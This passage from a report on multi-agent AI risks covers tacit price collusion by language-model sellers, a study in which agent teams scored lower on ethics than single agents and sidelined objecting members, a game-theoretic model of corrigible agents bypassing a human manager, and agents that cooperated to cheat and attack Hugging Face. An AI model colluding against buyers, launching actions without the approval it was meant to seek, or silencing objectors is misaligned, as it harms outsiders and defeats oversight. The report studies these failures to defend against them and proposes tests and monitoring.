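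Looking only for matched prices would also miss some harmful arrangements. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up the markets for several goods without communicating. If each firm is the only seller of a certain product, their prices needn't match. The paper also describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers, which weren't competitors, separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

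In this report, matching prices without an agreement counts as collusion if it keeps prices above the competitive level at buyers' expense, whether or not it is illegal. But companies can't expect to be excused because the model acted independently. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

### Teams that follow fewer principles than their members

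Agents that work for the same company can also harm outsiders. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1.

Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. The researchers based each one on a case in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. In the teams, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one member wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated a discussion among them. Language models then gave each proposal a score for business value and an "ethics score" for how well it followed the published principles on which Anthropic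 trains Claude.

The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to maximize views by choosing 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored these programs by the share of misinformation they recommended and the share of sepsis cases they missed.

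On average, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. Part of the difference came from refusals, because an agent that declines to write a proposal gets a perfect ethics score and does badly on business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) describes a lending task in which a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, which looks like a refusal, while a team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

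But refusals explain only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams overall, and 2.27 points higher once Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also preferred the single agents' work, giving it an average of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' work. The gap was somewhat larger with language-model graders, at 0.85 to 0.42.

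### How teams lose sight of the harm

The researchers read the agents' messages and found two likely causes, one of which was the division of labour. An agent that handled the whole problem always reasoned about ethics, but a team member that only searched the web or projected revenues often didn't. If the manager left an ethical constraint out of a subtask, the agent assigned to it tended to ignore the constraint.

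The other cause was how the teams handled disagreement. In the consultancy, some agents objected to a plan, but their colleagues ignored the objections and then stopped emailing the agents who had raised them. In the news task, one agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but it approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

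A team that can work around objectors needs only a few willing members. Suppose each agent refuses a task 80% of the time, so that one agent working alone does it 20% of the time. If ten agents decide independently, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Copies of one model are likely to refuse together, so the real increase should be smaller, but a group is still more likely than a single agent to include a willing member.

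The gap between teams and single agents depended heavily on the model. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

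With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap and the teams' business advantage both almost disappeared in two of the three settings. This suggests that much of the advantage had come from doing things the single agents wouldn't do. In the news task, Opus 4.5 was more careful both alone and in teams, so the gap stayed the same.

Shen's team didn't find a comparable gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send the other agents emails in the right format, so teamwork doesn't always make agents behave worse. Anthropic has released several models since Opus 4.5, which makes these figures weak evidence about current ones. But they do show that a team of agents needs to be tested even when a single agent gets a good result.

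### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

The same problem can arise in theory even when every agent has the same goals as its overseer. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible.

In one model, an agent can act, wait for a person to decide, or switch itself off. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6 if the person always decides correctly, because the person will block the action whenever it would lose 10. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to wait.

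People make mistakes, however, and a confident agent may expect to do better without them. If the agent's estimate of the gain follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait only when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

where β measures how error-prone the person is. When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if it expects a gain or loss of at most 0.5.

Now suppose agents A and B each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. A manager decides about any campaign whose agent waits, but an agent can also launch without asking. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, 40% of the budget goes to A's and 60% to B's. If B has switched itself off, waiting is worth 0.49 to A and launching is worth 0.48, so A waits. The same is true of B if A is off. If neither is off, the agents expect these results:

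| | B launches | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If B waits, A does slightly better by launching. Once A launches, B does better by launching too, and A then has no reason to go back to waiting. Both end up bypassing the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited. An agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

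This can happen even when the agents don't disagree. Suppose running both campaigns brings in an extra 0.15 because they reinforce each other. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the 0.5 limit. If the other campaign is already running, its own would add 0.55, so it launches without asking. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents stay corrigible together when the value of their joint actions is exactly the sum of the separate values. They found failures under many other ways of combining the values.

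This result depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose correctly, launching would never be better than waiting. The agents in the model also can't communicate, and communication might help them. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. This is a stag hunt in which each system should wait if it is more than one-third confident that the other will, and a believable message could provide that confidence.

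The theory is therefore a reason not to assume that a group of safe agents is safe. It is still compatible with encouraging cooperation, since agents that could agree to wait would be easier to control.

### Are cooperative agents safe agents?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated and helped one another, although they were meant to work separately. They would have scored high on an evaluation that measured only communication and mutual help.

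Whatever part subagent training played, Anderson argues that the group made its members' misconduct worse, partly because agents treated what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. But he notes that the agents that joined in may already have been trying to cheat on their task. In that case, cooperation spread the misconduct and made it more effective, but didn't start it.

One incident can't show how often this will happen, but it refutes the claim that agents are safe because they cooperate. Whether cooperation protects outsiders depends on the group's aim and on whether its members will refuse to help if that aim is harmful. Some agents object, as the ones that reported cheating at DeepMind did, but Shen's experiment shows how a group can continue without them.

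### Skills that serve exclusion and coercion

Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative skills can also serve exclusion and coercion. Suppose three agents divide 100 units by majority vote. An equal split gives each about 33, but any two can take 50 each and leave the third with nothing. The third agent can try to break up the pair by offering one of them 60, but if the two have already bound themselves to their deal, neither can accept. The better agents are at finding partners and making commitments, the more secure such a pair becomes.

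Coercion can work in the same way. Suppose A demands 40 from B and threatens to do damage that would cost B 60 and A 20. If B refuses, A only loses by carrying out the threat, so B can ignore it. But if A can commit in advance to carrying it out, B does better to pay 40 than lose 60. Understanding others well also helps an agent coerce them, because it knows what they most want to protect.

One reply is that some of these skills also help outsiders. Suppose one of the three sellers with an agreed price of 18 can make a promise that buyers can verify. It could offer all the buyers a price of 14 for the next year if they sign up now. It would earn 400 a round instead of 267, and the buyers would save 400. This would break up the cartel, and the other sellers couldn't easily punish that seller by cutting their own prices, because the buyers would already have signed.

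This reply is convincing only if outsiders can use the skill too. Buyers have to be able to check the promise, and enough of them have to sign. The sellers could also use verifiable promises among themselves to hold the price at 18. Even so, the reply supports developing some skills before others. Promises and evidence that anyone can check give outsiders a chance to protect themselves, while skill at private signalling mostly benefits the agents that share the signals.

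### Protecting people outside the group

Developers can test whether pricing agents are colluding by comparing prices with costs and then forcing one agent to cut its price for a few rounds. If the others also cut their prices and later return to a high level, retaliation is probably keeping the price up. Developers should repeat the test with the exact instructions they plan to use, since small differences in wording changed prices so much in Fish's experiment. Closing private channels is sensible, but the matched prices in Anthropic's game suggest it won't be enough.

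Developers should test a team of agents with the same division of work it will have in use. They can write important constraints into every subtask and send objections to a person, so that other agents can't drop the objector from the conversation. Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps didn't close the ethics gap. A reviewer that only checks whether another agent's code runs will miss the harm that code does to a patient.

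Where human approval matters, the platform should prevent agents from acting without it. In the advertising example, both agents would then do better by waiting than by switching themselves off. The manager should also see both campaigns together, since the value of each depends on the other. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family, because a monitor that shares the agents' weaknesses may fail when they do.
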